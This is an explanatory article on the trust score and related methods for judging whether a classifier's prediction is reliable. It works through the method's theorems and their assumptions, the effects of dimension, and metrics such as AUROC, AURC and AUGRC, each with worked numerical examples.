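Correct predictions of rare classes tend to get lower trust scores than equally clear predictions of common ones, so a single threshold for all classes will reject a larger share of them. This happens because the more examples a class has, the closer its nearest example is likely to be to the input, even if the input fits two classes equally well. If n examples are spread evenly over a region with D dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest is proportional to n^(−1/D). Kaur and colleagues used a version of ImageNet whose classes have between 5 and 1,280 images, so the largest class has 256 times as many as the smallest. With 256 times as many examples, the typical distance shrinks by a factor of 16 in two dimensions, or 1.3 in twenty.

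The filter can make this worse. It can't find a tenth neighbour in a class of five examples. In both programs, any α above zero puts the cut-off just below the largest radius, so every class loses at least one example unless its largest radii are tied. A class of 20 loses 5% of its examples even if the developer asked to remove 0.1%.

### Related scores

Several other scores, some older than the trust score, compare the same kinds of distance. The table shows their values for the worked example, with and without the stray point.

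| Score | What it computes | With the stray | Without it | More reliable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | distance to nearest other class ÷ distance to predicted class | 1.41 | 0.33 | higher |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio | distance to second-closest class ÷ distance to closest class | 1.41 | 3.00 | higher |
| Nonconformity score of A | distance to A ÷ distance to nearest other class | 0.71 | 3.00 | lower |
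| Neighbour share | share of the 3 nearest examples with label A | 33% | 0% | higher |
| Distance-based surprise | distance to nearest example of A ÷ that example's distance to the nearest other class | 1.00 | 0.75 | lower |

Jiang and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour ratio as a baseline. It doesn't depend on the classifier's prediction and measures only how clearly the input belongs to one class. Without the stray, the ratio is high because the input clearly belongs to B, even though the classifier predicted A. When the prediction is the closest class, the ratio equals the unfiltered trust score. Otherwise, the trust score is below 1, while the ratio is always at least 1. If the prediction is the second-closest class (the only other possibility with two classes), the trust score is the reciprocal of the ratio. If the predicted class is further away, the trust score is even lower. Comparing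 the two therefore shows how much it helps to know which class the classifier picked.

The nonconformity score comes from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability. The guarantee requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, defines the nearest-neighbour version of the score, which is the reciprocal of the unfiltered trust score. Jiang and colleagues do not cite this work, though it appeared a decade before theirs.

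Shafer and Vovk also compare a new example's score with the scores of the known examples, which the trust score does not do. They classify an iris with a sepal length of 6.8, using 24 other plants of two species. The nearest *versicolor* has a length of 6.7 and the nearest *setosa* 5.5. The nonconformity score is 0.1/1.3 = 0.077 for *versicolor* and 1.3/0.1 = 13 for *setosa*, so a classifier that predicts *versicolor* gets an unfiltered trust score of 13. To judge whether 0.077 is low, they label the new plant *versicolor*, compute the same ratio for all 25 plants, and count how many ratios are at least as high. There are 8, so the p-value is 8/25 = 0.32. For *setosa*, the p-value is 2/25 = 0.08.

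The plant's trust score of 13 is worse than the scores of 17 of the other 24 plants. Most of those 17 have a nonconformity score of 0 because another plant of their own species has exactly the same length. The p-value puts these ratios on a common scale from 0 to 1, which partly answers the NeurIPS reviewer who objected that users can't tell whether a given trust score is good. However, a p-value of 0.32 doesn't mean that the prediction has a 32% chance of being right. When both distances are zero, the tutorial sets 0/0 to 0, the best possible nonconformity score, whereas Google's program gives the same tie the worst possible trust score.

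The extra step is slow because the program has to recompute the scores of all n examples for every new input and every possible label. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi, 2021) describes a faster method that gives identical results. The method stores each example's nearest distances in advance and changes them only if the new input is closer. For m inputs and ℓ labels, the running time then grows with nℓm instead of n²ℓm, after a one-time preparation that grows with n².

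Counting neighbours is cruder than measuring distances, because with three neighbours the share can take only four values. But it is also steadier, since one stray example can change the count by only one. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, gets finer counts by using every layer of a network. At each layer, it finds the 75 training examples whose activations are most similar to the input's. For each candidate label, it then counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. It converts this count to a p-value by comparing it with the counts for 750 or 850 held-out examples. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value, so it replaces the classifier's prediction, whereas the trust score only assesses it. Accuracy hardly changed. On photographs of house numbers, for example, it rose from 90.6% to 90.9%.

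Their method has to store the activations of every layer, and the early layers of their networks had tens of thousands each, so they used approximate search. The method also exposed errors in the test data. When they looked at images where its confident prediction differed from the recorded label, they found digits that someone had plainly mislabelled.

Distance-based surprise comes from software testing, where Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, wanted to pick test inputs that differ from what a network saw in training. The score is still in use, and *MetaSel* (2025) includes it among the methods it compares for selecting test inputs. It resembles the trust score upside down, but its second distance starts from the input's nearest neighbour in the predicted class, not from the input. It also groups the training examples by the class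 the network predicts for them. A mislabelled example therefore does no harm as long as the network has not learned the wrong label. (The table assumes that it has.)

The different starting point changes what the numbers mean. If the input lies on the straight line between its neighbour and the other class, the trust score equals 1/surprise − 1. A surprise of 0.5 is then the halfway point, and the 0.75 in the table corresponds to the trust score of 0.33. The two scores rank inputs on that line identically, but they disagree about the effect of adding the stray. The trust score rises because a member of A is now close to the input, while the surprise also rises because that member is right next to class B.

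The trust score and the surprise differ most for inputs that are far from every class. For example, the input (−100,−100), with A as the predicted class, is 141.4 from A and 148.5 from B. Its trust score is therefore 1.05, about the same as for a point midway between the two squares, but its surprise is 141.4/7.07 = 20. As an input moves further away, its surprise grows without limit, while its trust score approaches 1 because the gap between the classes becomes small compared with either distance. A trust score near 1 can therefore mean that the input lies between two classes or that it resembles neither of them.

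## What the trust score is proved to show

Jiang and colleagues prove four theorems about their method. Theorems 1 to 3 show that, given enough data, the examples the filter keeps approximate the region where a class is actually dense. Theorem 4 links high and low trust scores to the choice the Bayes-optimal classifier would make. It relies on a strong assumption about the data, which fails in some ordinary cases.

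### Finding the dense region

Suppose we could see the whole distribution of a class, not just a sample. Its density f(x) is high where members of the class are common. The true high-density set is the region that remains after we cut away the thinnest part, which holds a share α of the class:

H_α(f) = {x : f(x) ≥ λ_α}

Here λ_α is the density level that cuts off exactly that share. Jiang and colleagues measure the gap between this region and the kept examples by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. This distance is small only if no kept example lies far outside the region and no part of the region lies far from a kept example.

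By Theorem 1, this gap goes to zero as the number of examples n grows, as long as k grows at a suitable rate. With D features, the following holds with high probability:

gap ≤ C · [n^(−1/(2D)) + (log n / k)^(1/(2β))]

The constant C depends on the distribution. The exponent β describes how the density changes near the edge of the dense region. At a distance r from the edge, the density differs from λ_α by roughly r^β. The theorem also requires a continuous density on a bounded space and a dense region that is not arbitrarily thin.

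The condition on k requires it to grow at least as fast as log n, and the experiments don't meet this condition because they fix k at 10. If k is fixed, the second term increases with the number of examples. For 10,000 examples and β = 1, the term is 0.96 at k = 10 and 0.30 at k = 100.

Theorem 2 covers data that lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. If a camera circles a statue, each picture may consist of 3,072 numbers, but a single angle determines all of them, so the pictures lie on a closed curve with dimension d = 1. The bound is the same, with d in place of D. The surface must be smooth and have no edges, and the density on it must stay above a positive minimum. The developer doesn't need to know the surface or its dimension.

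Theorem 3 adds noise by letting a share η of the class come from anywhere in the D-dimensional space, while the rest lie exactly on the surface. If the filter removes a share α larger than η, the bound still depends only on d. With η = 5% and α = 10%, the filter in effect removes the noise points and then the 5.3% of surface examples in the sparsest regions, since (α − η)/(1 − η) = 0.053. It can find the noise points because they are isolated. In a small ball of radius r around a point on the surface, the ratio of noise points to surface examples shrinks at least as fast as r^(D−d).

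Jiang and colleagues present this as the realistic case of data near a surface, but it covers only part of that case. A real camera adds a little noise to every pixel, so no picture lies exactly on the surface.

### From distances to the most probable class

Theorem 4 assumes that the conditions of Theorem 3 hold for every class. It therefore requires α to be above zero and doesn't cover the unfiltered score, which Jiang and colleagues used on images and which Google's and Seldon's programs compute by default.

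Write M_c for the true dense region of class c. The extra assumption involves a margin γ between 0 and 1. For every input x and any two classes i and j,

if d(x, M_i) / d(x, M_j) < 1 − γ, then P(i | x) > P(j | x)

In words, a class whose dense region is proportionally nearer, by more than the margin, is also the more probable class. Let a be the distance from x to the dense region of the predicted class, b the distance to that of the nearest other class, and ε_n the largest gap that the filter leaves in any class. Write h* for the Bayes-optimal classifier. If n is large enough, then with high probability

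ξ < 1 − γ − [ε_n/(a + ε_n)] · (b/a + 1) implies h(x) ≠ h*(x)

1/ξ < 1 − γ − [ε_n/(b + ε_n)] · (a/b + 1) implies h(x) = h*(x)

This holds for all inputs and all classifiers at once, including a classifier that learned from the same examples.

With unlimited data, ε_n is zero and the trust score ξ is b/a. A score below 1 − γ then implies that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a score above 1/(1 − γ) implies that they agree. A score in between implies neither. For γ = 0.2, the two cut-offs are 0.8 and 1.25. If an input is 4 units from the predicted class and 3 from the nearest other class, its score is 0.75, which implies disagreement. If the nearest other class is 6 units away instead, the score is 1.5, which implies agreement. At 4.5 units, the score is 1.125, which implies neither.

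In the proof of this simplified version, a score of 0.75 means that some other class is nearer than the predicted class by more than the margin. By assumption, that other class is more probable, so the Bayes-optimal classifier would not pick the predicted class. A score of 1.5 means that the predicted class is nearer than every other class by more than the margin, so it is the most probable. These conclusions follow almost entirely from the assumption. The first three theorems add only that distances in the sample approach the true ones.

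With a finite sample, the inconclusive band is wider, especially close to the classes. Suppose ε_n is 0.1 and γ is 0.2. For an input 2 units from the predicted class and 1 from another, the cut-off for disagreement drops from 0.8 to 0.73. If both distances are ten times smaller, the cut-off drops to 0.3. A user can't compute these cut-offs, because γ and ε_n depend on the unknown distribution.

Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and Lechner (2021), in *Pointwise Confidence scores with provable guarantees*, object that every input might fall in the inconclusive band, and that Jiang and colleagues don't discuss when this happens. The objection is fair. For example, if an input lies inside the dense regions of two classes, both distances are zero and their ratio is undefined. Even a good classifier makes many of its errors there, because the classes overlap. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also object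 that the result holds only with high probability over the inputs. This seems to be a misreading, since the theorem covers every input once the training sample is typical.

### When the nearer class is the less probable one

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also call the distance assumption strong, and an example with a rare class beside a common one shows why. Suppose blood test readings are normally distributed around 50 for healthy people and around 100 for ill people, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and one person in 100 is ill. Cutting off the outermost 4.6% of each group leaves dense regions from 30 to 70 and from 80 to 120.

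A patient with a reading of 77 is 7 units from the healthy region and 3 from the ill one. A classifier that predicts "healthy" gets a trust score of 3/7 = 0.43, far below 0.8. But "healthy" is the Bayes-optimal choice. A reading of 77 is 2.7 times as common among ill people as among healthy people, but there are 99 times as many healthy people, so about 36 healthy people have this reading for every ill one.

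A larger margin doesn't solve the problem. A reading of 82 lies inside the ill region, so the score for "healthy" is 0, which is below 1 − γ whatever the margin. Yet 75% of people with that reading are healthy, and the Bayes-optimal classifier doesn't switch to "ill" until 84.2.

The assumption fails because the position of a dense region doesn't depend on how common the class is. A vote among the k nearest examples does reflect how common each class is, since most examples with readings near 77 come from healthy people. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) proves that, with enough data and a suitable k, such a vote is likely to agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier at any input where the class probabilities are far enough from 50%. At 77 they are 97% and 3%, so the vote would classify this patient correctly.

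### Agreement is not correctness

Even where the assumption holds, a high score implies only that the predicted label is the most likely one, and Jiang and colleagues concede that this label can still be wrong. With two classes, it may be right barely more than half the time, and with ten classes, barely more than 10% of the time. Kaur and colleagues therefore add a condition when they use the theorem, which is that the Bayes-optimal classifier has a low error rate.

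A low score supports a firmer conclusion than a high score does, because if another class is more probable than the predicted one, the prediction has less than a 50% chance of being right, no matter how many classes there are.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues directly estimate a lower bound on the probability that a label is correct. They assume that the probability of a label changes by at most a known amount, λ, per unit of distance. Their method divides the space into cells, finds the share of examples in each cell that have the label, and subtracts an allowance for sampling error and for how much the probability can change within the cell. The bound holds with high probability.

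They consider this assumption weaker than the one behind Theorem 4, but some assumption is necessary. They prove that if we know only that a family of classifiers contains one with a low error rate, no useful score can avoid overstating the confidence of some predictions. In *Identifying Regions of Trusted Predictions*, Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that confidence in any prediction depends on prior knowledge of the data.

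The cells also need to contain examples. With two features that range from 0 to 1, there are 400 cells with sides of 0.05. With 20 features, there are about 10²⁶, and nearly all of them are empty.

### What dimension costs

The trust score has a similar problem, which appears in the term n^(−1/(2D)) of Theorem 1 and comes from the filter's cut-off. With n examples, the sampling error in the share we remove is about 1/√n, or 1% for 10,000 examples, and the proof has to convert that share into a distance. A square with 1% of the area of the unit square has sides of 0.1, while a 20-dimensional cube with 1% of the volume of the unit cube has sides of 0.79. These lengths are the values of n^(−1/(2D)) at this n for D = 2 and D = 20.

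The bound also contains unknown constants, so 0.79 is not an actual distance. The term shrinks slowly as examples are added. Halving it takes 2^(2D) times as many examples, which is 16 times as many for two features and about a trillion times as many for 20.

Distances also become less informative as the number of features, D, grows. A squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. If the features are independent and similar, the average of this sum grows in proportion to D but its spread grows only in proportion to √D, so the differences between distances become small relative to the distances themselves. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points whose features follow a bell curve. In 300 dimensions, most distances were around 25 and none was below 20. The paper also describes hubs, which are points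 that are the nearest neighbour of many others without being meaningfully close to them. A hub in one class could inflate the trust scores of many predictions of that class.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, prove that under broad conditions, the ratio of a query point's distance from the farthest data point to its distance from the nearest approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. In their simulation with a million uniformly random points, the ratio was around 10 million in one dimension but only 4 in 20 dimensions. A trust score is also a ratio of two distances from an input to data points, so on data like the 20-dimensional set it would typically lie between 1/4 and 4, whatever the labels.

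They also identify two exceptions. In one, the data form tight clusters and the input falls inside one of them, so that cluster is clearly nearer than the rest, even in high dimensions. This helps with typical members of well-separated classes. The original problem remains for inputs outside every cluster, and those are often the inputs for which a user most wants a reliability score.

The other exception is data with few underlying degrees of freedom. When Beyer and colleagues placed points on a flat plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the distances behaved as they do in two dimensions. Theorems 2 and 3 rely on the same kind of structure. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of underlying degrees of freedom in real images from how quickly the distances to successive neighbours grow. The last column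 below shows the term from Theorem 2 calculated with their estimates.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension d | Training images per class (approx.) | n^(−1/(2d)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 6,000 | 0.54–0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 5,000 | 0.72–0.85 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 1,280 | 0.87–0.92 |

If d were the raw number of features, every value in the last column would be above 0.99, so the low intrinsic dimension helps, but only partly. Even at d = 13, halving the term for CIFAR-10 would take 67 million times as many images. The dimension estimates are for whole datasets, and a single class may well have a lower dimension.

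Theorem 3 doesn't cover noise in every feature. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, derive the probability that such noise leaves the order of two distances unchanged. Suppose one stored example has the same true features as the input and another differs from the input in each of 100 features by half a standard deviation of the noise. For bell-shaped noise, their formula gives a 75% chance that the matching example is still the nearer one. Adding 900 features that differ just as much raises the chance to 98%, while adding 900 that contain only noise lowers it to 59%. So a large number of features isn't harmful in itself if enough of them help to tell the examples apart.

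Noise can bring the ratio of the distances close to 1 without changing which distance is smaller. In the case with 1,000 informative features, noise adds about 2,000 to each squared distance (in units of the noise variance), and the real difference adds only 250 to one of them. If the two examples belong to different classes, the unfiltered trust score is about √(2,250/2,000) = 1.06 for a prediction of the matching example's class and 0.94 for the other. A cut-off at 1 would usually separate the two predictions, but with γ = 0.2 both scores are well inside the range where Theorem 4 would imply nothing.

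## Measuring which score finds the errors

To compare two reliability scores for one classifier, we need labelled test data that wasn't used to fit the classifier or the scores. We run the classifier on this data, mark each prediction as correct or wrong, and rank the predictions by each score. Wrong predictions rank lower under the better score.

When errors are rare, we can't judge a score simply by picking a cut-off, flagging every prediction that scores below it as an error, and counting how often the decision to flag or not is right. One network that Jiang and colleagues used classifies handwritten digits with 99.07% accuracy, so a detector that never flags anything is right 99.07% of the time but finds no errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out this problem and chose measures that take every possible cut-off into account.

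### Ten predictions, two of them wrong

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two wrong. Two scores, A and B, sort them from most trusted (place 1) to least trusted (place 10):

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Score B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Jiang and colleagues measure precision at a percentile. To test how well a score identifies trustworthy predictions, they keep those above a given percentile of the score and compute the share that is correct. At the 50th percentile, each score keeps its top five predictions, of which 80% are correct for A and 100% for B. To test how well a score identifies suspicious predictions, they take the lowest-scoring ones and compute the share that is wrong. Among the four least trusted predictions, 25% are wrong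 for A and 50% for B. Among the two least trusted, 50% are wrong for both, so two scores can tie at one percentile and differ at another. Jiang and colleagues therefore plot precision at every percentile. This gives a fuller comparison, but if the curves cross, neither score is better at every percentile.

AUROC summarizes the whole ranking as the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one. Eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 correct-wrong pairs. Under A, three correct predictions rank above the error in place 4 and seven rank above the error in place 9, so the AUROC is 10/16 = 0.625. Under B, six correct predictions rank above one error and eight above the other, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1.

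AUPR-Error treats the errors as what we are looking for. We go up the list from the bottom and track precision (the share of predictions so far that are wrong) and recall (the share of all errors found so far). AUPR-Error is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each error. Under A, the errors are second and seventh from the bottom, so AUPR-Error is the average of 1/2 and 2/7, or 0.39. Under B, they are first and fourth, so it is the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75.

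The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of errors that a user still accepts when the cut-off is low enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions. With only eight correct predictions, 95% means all eight. Under A, the user must accept everything down to place 10, which includes both errors (100%). Under B, the user can stop at place 9 and accepts one of the two (50%). The measure comes from work on unfamiliar inputs. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the "false positives" are unfamiliar pictures that pass as familiar ones. Papers on error detection can use the same name for the measure, but there the false positives are misclassified pictures that pass as correct.

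### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

Coverage is the share of predictions that a user accepts at a given cut-off, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. At 50% coverage, A's selective risk is 20% and B's is 0%. Selective risk is one minus the precision for trustworthy predictions, so the 2018 plots are curves of risk against coverage turned upside down.

AURC is the area under that curve. For n predictions, Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, computes it as

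AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + ... + R_n) / n

where R_k is the error rate among the k most trusted predictions. For A, the ten values are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 2/9 and 2/10, and their average is 0.131. For B, the first six are 0 and the rest are 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10, which gives 0.058. Lower is better.

Even a perfect score can't get an AURC of 0 here, because someone who accepts all ten predictions accepts both errors. With the errors in places 9 and 10, the AURC is (1/9 + 2/10)/10 = 0.031. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, 0.2. The normalised AURC places a score between these two:

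normalised AURC = (AURC − best possible AURC) / (error rate − best possible AURC)

This is the scale from 0 (best) to 1 (random) that Cattelan and Silva used for the ImageNet networks. A gets 0.59 and B gets 0.16.

| Measure | Score A | Score B | Perfect order | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct among the top five | 80% | 100% | 100% | higher |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 | higher |
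| AUPR-Error | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1 | higher |
| False positive rate at 95% true positive rate | 100% | 50% | 0% | lower |
| AURC | 0.131 | 0.058 | 0.031 | lower |
| Normalised AURC | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0 | lower |

B wins on every row because its list contains no more errors than A's down to any place. Real comparisons are rarely so clean.

### When the classifiers differ

AUPR-Error depends heavily on how often the classifier is wrong, even when the score separates errors from correct predictions equally well. Suppose a cut-off flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions. If 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, 40 of the 135 flagged predictions are errors, a precision of 30%. If 200 are wrong, 160 of the 240 flagged predictions are errors, and the precision is 67%.

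In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, MSP had a lower AUROC on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 but a higher AUPR-Error (62% against 43%). The CIFAR-100 network misclassified 21% of its images and the CIFAR-10 network 5%, and random scores would have AUPR-Errors of roughly those same percentages. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that a higher AUPR-Error can mean either better error detection or just a worse classifier.

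AURC has the opposite bias. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time has an expected AURC of 0.01 even if it sorts its predictions at random, which is better than the 0.031 of a perfect order in our example. This is fine for choosing a whole system, since a user benefits from fewer errors as well as from finding them, but it is a problem if we want to know which score is better.

AUROC doesn't depend directly on the error rate, but it can still reward a worse classifier. Suppose that, under score A, the prediction in place 10 also becomes wrong. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. There are now 21 pairs, and the correct prediction ranks higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC rises from 0.625 to 0.81 because the new error is easy to find. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues that using AUROC and AUPR therefore implicitly encourages researchers to sacrifice accuracy.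 Galil and colleagues answer that this doesn't happen in practice. Across their 523 ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. That's good evidence about classifiers in general, but a comparison between two particular methods could still favor the less accurate one.

The trust score, MSP and the logit margin don't change the classifier's predictions, so all three are tested on the same errors. Many other methods retrain the classifier or change how it makes predictions, so each has its own set of errors to detect. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that AUROC and AUPR values from different models cannot be compared directly.

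Jaeger and colleagues found that AUROC and AURC ranked two methods differently on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet is a second network that estimates how reliable the classifier's prediction is. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100, where lower is better), because the averaging also prevented some errors. Both detecting errors and preventing them matter to a user who wants as few unnoticed errors as possible.

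### The criticism of AURC

For that reason, Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure in 2022. Traub, Bungert and colleagues, three of whom had also made that recommendation, proposed replacing it in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). They object to the weight that AURC gives to confident errors. An error near the top of the list counts for a lot in the selective risk when the user has accepted very few predictions, and it stays in every later value too. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in place 1 adds 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in place 5,000.

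We can add a score C to our example, with its errors in places 3 and 10. Its AUROC is 0.625, the same as A's, but its AURC is 0.153 against A's 0.131. Compared with A, C has one error a place higher and the other a place lower, and the first change worsens AURC far more than the second improves it.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than another but a worse AURC. Its AURC was worse mainly because of four very confident errors out of 446. The most confident errors of both methods were on pictures that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. A few labelling mistakes can therefore change which method has the better AURC, which is worrying when the classifiers are this accurate.

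Their replacement starts from the generalised risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all predictions, accepted or not. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. For A, it is 0.08, meaning that if we average over all coverages, 8 in every 100 predictions are errors that the user accepts. B gets 0.04 and C gets 0.08. If acc is the classifier's accuracy, then

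AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

For A, this is 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.08. By this formula, AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. The damaged classifier from above gets 0.085, slightly worse than before, as it should. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets.

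The formula also implies a limit on AUGRC's usefulness, which *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) explains. If two scores share a classifier, acc is the same for both, so AUGRC and AUROC always rank them in the same order. AUGRC therefore adds nothing to AUROC when deciding whether the trust score or MSP is better for a given classifier. It helps when the methods being compared have different accuracies.

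No area metric can replace checking the selective risk at the coverage a user plans to use. A and C tie on AUROC and AUGRC, but at 30% coverage A has a selective risk of 0% and C has 33%, while at 90% coverage A has 22% and C has 11%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports such a conflict in one of its experiments, where a method had a good area under its risk curve because it did well at coverages of 50% to 70%, but was inferior at 80%.

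### Few errors, few runs

The digit network is 99.07% accurate and makes 93 errors on 10,000 test pictures, so the real sample size for many of these measures is 93. AUROC is the share of correct predictions that rank above an error, averaged over all the errors. Moving a single error from the bottom of the list to the top therefore lowers AUROC by 1/93, or 1.1 percentage points.

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, compared the two scores on a digit network of the same design:

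| Measure | MSP | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.63% | 98.20% |
| AUPR-Error | 35.05% | 35.88% |
| False positive rate at 95% true positive rate | 5.56% | 10.00% |

The trust score is ahead by AUPR-Error and behind by the other two measures. The gap in the last row looks large, but the percentages are what we would get if the network made 90 errors and the user accepted 5 of them with MSP and 9 with the trust score. The AUROC gap is less than half of what one error can cause. I.e. the table doesn't really tell us which score is better for this network. (They also report AUPR-Success, which treats correct predictions as the target. It was at least 99.98% for both scores, as it nearly always is when errors are this rare.)

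We can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the results depend on the choice of test pictures. We draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, recompute the results for both scores, and do this many times. Traub and colleagues used 500 such samples. Resampling the test pictures doesn't account for retraining the network from a different random start, which can change both the errors and the scores. So they also averaged over several training runs, usually five, but ten for a set of tissue images where results were volatile.

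Gogulapati trained one network from one random start and says that this limits the conclusions. MSP had an AUROC of 0.9230 and entropy had 0.9233. The network made 708 errors on the test set, so a single error can shift the AUROC by 0.0014, nearly five times the difference between the two scores.

Extra runs help less if they share data. For their smaller datasets, Jiang and colleagues averaged over 20 random half-and-half splits and drew bands of one standard error. The same examples appear in many of the splits, so the runs are not independent, and the bands are probably narrower than they would be with 20 fresh datasets. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) instead compares eight methods on 125 small datasets. A score that wins on most of them is unlikely to have done so by luck, even if each result is noisy.

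### Ties, rounding and formulas

MSP can also do worse in a comparison because of rounding. In the usual 32-bit format, a probability extremely close to 1 is stored as exactly 1. With two classes, a logit margin of 18 is enough for this to happen. MSP then can't rank these predictions because they all have the same score. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of the CIFAR-10 predictions of a large and very accurate vision transformer. The AUROC of MSP was 85.9% in 32 bits and 94.9% in 64 bits. This nine-point difference is far larger than the gain claimed for most proposed scores, so it is worth checking for rounding whenever MSP does surprisingly badly on a very confident network. The logit margin avoids the problem because it is computed without the softmax.

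Ties also make AURC ambiguous, because its value depends on the order of the tied predictions. Gogulapati averages over all possible orders, which seems the fairest solution.

Even without ties, AURC has several formulas. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by its width. With that method, A and B would get 0.134 and 0.053 instead of 0.131 and 0.058. The paper also warns against pooling predictions from classifiers that have different temperatures, since their confidences are not on the same scale. AUGRC also has more than one formula, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) notes that the choice can change a comparison. The alternative formula adds an amount proportional to the error rate, which preserves the order of two scores for one classifier but may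 change the order of two classifiers. It's safest to recompute every value with the same program rather than copy numbers from different papers.

### NetTrustScore grades the classifier

A measure with a confusingly similar name does something else entirely. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from what they call question-answer trust. If the classifier gives its prediction the confidence C, then

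question-answer trust = C^α if the prediction is correct, and (1 − C)^β if it is wrong

Wong and colleagues set α and β to 1, so a prediction with 90% confidence gets a question-answer trust of 0.9 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. We need the true label to know which value applies, and once we have it, we already know whether to believe the prediction. So question-answer trust cannot serve as a reliability score for a new input, although they describe it as quantifying the trustworthiness of an individual answer.

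It can, however, grade a classifier on labelled data. The average for each class shows where a network does badly. For instance, all four networks that Wong and colleagues tested on 2,500 ImageNet pictures had low values for "screen" and "monitor". NetTrustScore averages over all the classes to give one number for the whole network. The most accurate of the four, a ResNet-50, got 0.776. It was right on 75.6% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 0.887 when right and 0.565 when wrong. The score follows from these figures, since 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × (1 − 0.565) is about 0.776.

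NetTrustScore has a serious weakness as a grade, because a network can score high even when its confidence neither ranks its predictions nor matches their true chance of being right. If the ResNet-50 gave every prediction 100% confidence, its confidence would be useless for finding errors, but its NetTrustScore would still be 0.756, whatever α and β are. That is higher than the other three networks scored. If it gave every prediction 75.6% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated, it would score only 0.631 with α and β at 1.

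## Choosing between the trust score and softmax confidence

Researchers have compared the trust score with MSP on well over a hundred datasets. On tables of measurements, either score can be much better than the other. On images, MSP is usually at least as good.

### Tables of measurements

Most of the original evidence for the trust score comes from small tables, in which each example is a row of measurements or answers. Jiang and colleagues took five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use for benchmarks. On each, they trained a neural network, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and logistic regression (which separates classes with flat boundaries). The trust score identified both correct and wrong predictions with consistently higher precision than the classifier's own confidence. It also beat the nearest-neighbour ratio, which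 ignores the classifier's prediction, so taking the predicted class into account helps.

In another experiment, a neural network was trained for increasing lengths of time on a dataset of handwritten digits. The trust score remained better than the network's softmax confidence at indicating which predictions to trust, but its advantage shrank as the network became more accurate.

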